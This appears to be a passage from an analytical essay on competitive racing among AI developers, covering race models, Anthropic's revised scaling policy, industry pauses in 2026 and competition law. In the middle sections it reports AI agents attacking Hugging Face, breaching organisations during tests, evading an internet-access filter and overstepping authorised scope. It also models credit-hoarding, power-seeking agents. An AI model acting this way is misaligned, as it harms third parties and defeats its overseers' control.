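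Fudenberg and Koh also conclude that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The conclusion is different for a race where teams choose once, since knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. Firms that can respond to each other may use the same knowledge to check that a rival is still holding back. Today's developers seem more like these firms, because they release models every few weeks and watch each other closely.

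The number of rivals also matters in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In its main example, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with 53% for two racing labs and 81% for four. If a single rule made every lab devote the same share of its computing power to research, and that share were chosen to maximise the labs' joint value, the three labs would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

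In this example, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, whereas the common rule requires only 0.0025. Most of the difference arises because waiting gives rivals a better chance of winning the commercial prize. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

These figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the three labs would devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore can't show that real labs race because of the prize. Its results on remedies are more useful. In the model, if every lab raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall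 only to about 54%. If one lab slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down too, but by less.

### How hard AI developers compete

The lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by about four months. A developer that paused for half a year could therefore expect to fall behind both its main rivals and open-weight models, which people can run themselves.

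Customers also have many providers to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) reports that the largest provider on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models, had a 19% market share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, was near 1,150, about what nine firms of equal size would produce. One platform is a poor sample of all AI use, and OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily. Chinese organisations also released 79 of the 164 frontier models counted in 2025, against 68 from American ones, so a rule that bound only American companies would not cover many of their rivals.

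### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

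Anthropic's stated reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

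Besides rivalry, Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic quotes a RAND report's assessment that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would have faced the same obstacles, though it could have waited for a solution without losing its customers.

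Critics say Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't think the Wall Street Journal was wrong to blame competitive pressure for the change, though he thinks it oversimplified. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The warning makes the change less of a betrayal, but it also means the original promise always depended on what rivals did.

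I think this is fairly strong evidence that rivalry weakened a safeguard. Anthropic gave rivalry as a main reason for the change in its own policy, although a company has an interest in presenting a commercial decision as a collective problem. It gave up a promise about future conduct, which doesn't by itself mean that it tested any model less carefully.

The same policy had earlier led rivals to do more. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies added filters similar to Anthropic's to block bioweapon requests. Rivals seem to have matched the measures that were affordable. Anthropic says it could implement its 2025 safeguards at reasonable cost, whereas it would have lost its position if it had paused for long. The new policy contains commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident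 that other relevant developers are doing the same, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

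On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. A week later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

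The AI systems' own conduct was the immediate cause of each pause. Outsiders helped expose it, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. There is little sign that customers forced any of the pauses. Regulators may have encouraged caution, but the timing makes it hard to give them the main credit. A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack began only in September, after the first pauses, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had started investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or a worse accident probably mattered too, though the companies' announcements don't show how much.

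Rivals neither caused nor prevented these pauses. OpenAI stopped work while other developers kept releasing models, which counts against the claim that a developer under intense competition can never stop work. But the August pauses lasted weeks, whereas Gan's common rule would add years. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on advanced cyber requests, on 3 September, two days after it said that the model had reached its highest level of cybersecurity risk.

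The shelved release is the best real example so far of a developer removing a system for something close to power-seeking. It supports Boudry and Friederich's expectation that the people who select AI systems will reject those that overstep. It doesn't show how often developers remove such systems, because outsiders don't know how many versions overstepped unnoticed. OpenAI could also have used parts of the shelved model in its successors.

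### Agreeing on a pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

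Altman's promise is another case of a rival copying a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since the essay argued for slowing down together, but it does show that a company can support a collective slowdown without slowing down alone. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety concerns.

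On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before. Audits could still raise the removal rate if auditors can block a release or embarrass a company into delaying one.

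#### What competition law allows

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but agreeing with rivals to slow down is riskier. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. Courts might treat a private agreement to delay better AI models similarly.

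Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, because companies have also colluded to avoid making their products safer or cleaner. In 1969, the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case was settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI agreement that limited safety work along with capabilities could do similar harm.

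Developers have more freedom to cooperate on how to test models. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research and technical standards against their effects on competition, so a shared test for whether an agent evades shutdown would be much easier to defend than a shared release date. Companies may also jointly ask a government to limit the pace of AI development. If a law sets that limit, each company can obey it without an agreement with the others.

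Fudenberg and Koh's form of restraint might not need an agreement. Under American law, a company may generally hold back because it expects its rival to do the same, as long as the two haven't agreed to it. But this restraint works best when each company can see the other's unreleased models, and competitors who exchange such information may be accused of collusion. Independent evaluators could reduce that risk by publishing only whether a model has passed a safety threshold.

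Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A legal limit on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and might help smaller companies catch up. But requiring every developer to buy a costly licence would hold back smaller companies, leaving fewer rivals to check the leaders' power.

### From weaker checks to power-seeking

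Skipping safety tests favours power-seeking AI only if power-seeking already brings an advantage. Suppose competition leads developers to test less, and the removal rate for agents that hoard credits falls from 6% to 3% a round. If hoarding gives these agents a 5% advantage, their share shrinks at the old rate and grows at the new one. But if they lose 2% of their renewals because customers dislike hoarding, their share shrinks at either rate. Neither Anthropic's change of policy nor the racing models provide evidence that power-seeking brings an advantage.

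In the racing models, disaster can occur without selection. Gan's model assumes that more capable systems are more likely to pursue unintended goals and better at escaping control, so danger rises with capability. Armstrong and colleagues don't specify the kind of disaster. A single reckless release could cause a disaster even if customers would have rejected that system within a month.

Slower development also does not stop selection among agents already in use, because customers can still renew some agents and drop others during a pause in training. If customers reconsider monthly and nobody removes hoarders, a hoarding variant with a 5% advantage would grow from 1% of agents to about 2.4% during Gan's 18-month race, and to about 23% during the 69 months under the common rule. The extra time would help only if overseers used it to find and remove hoarders.
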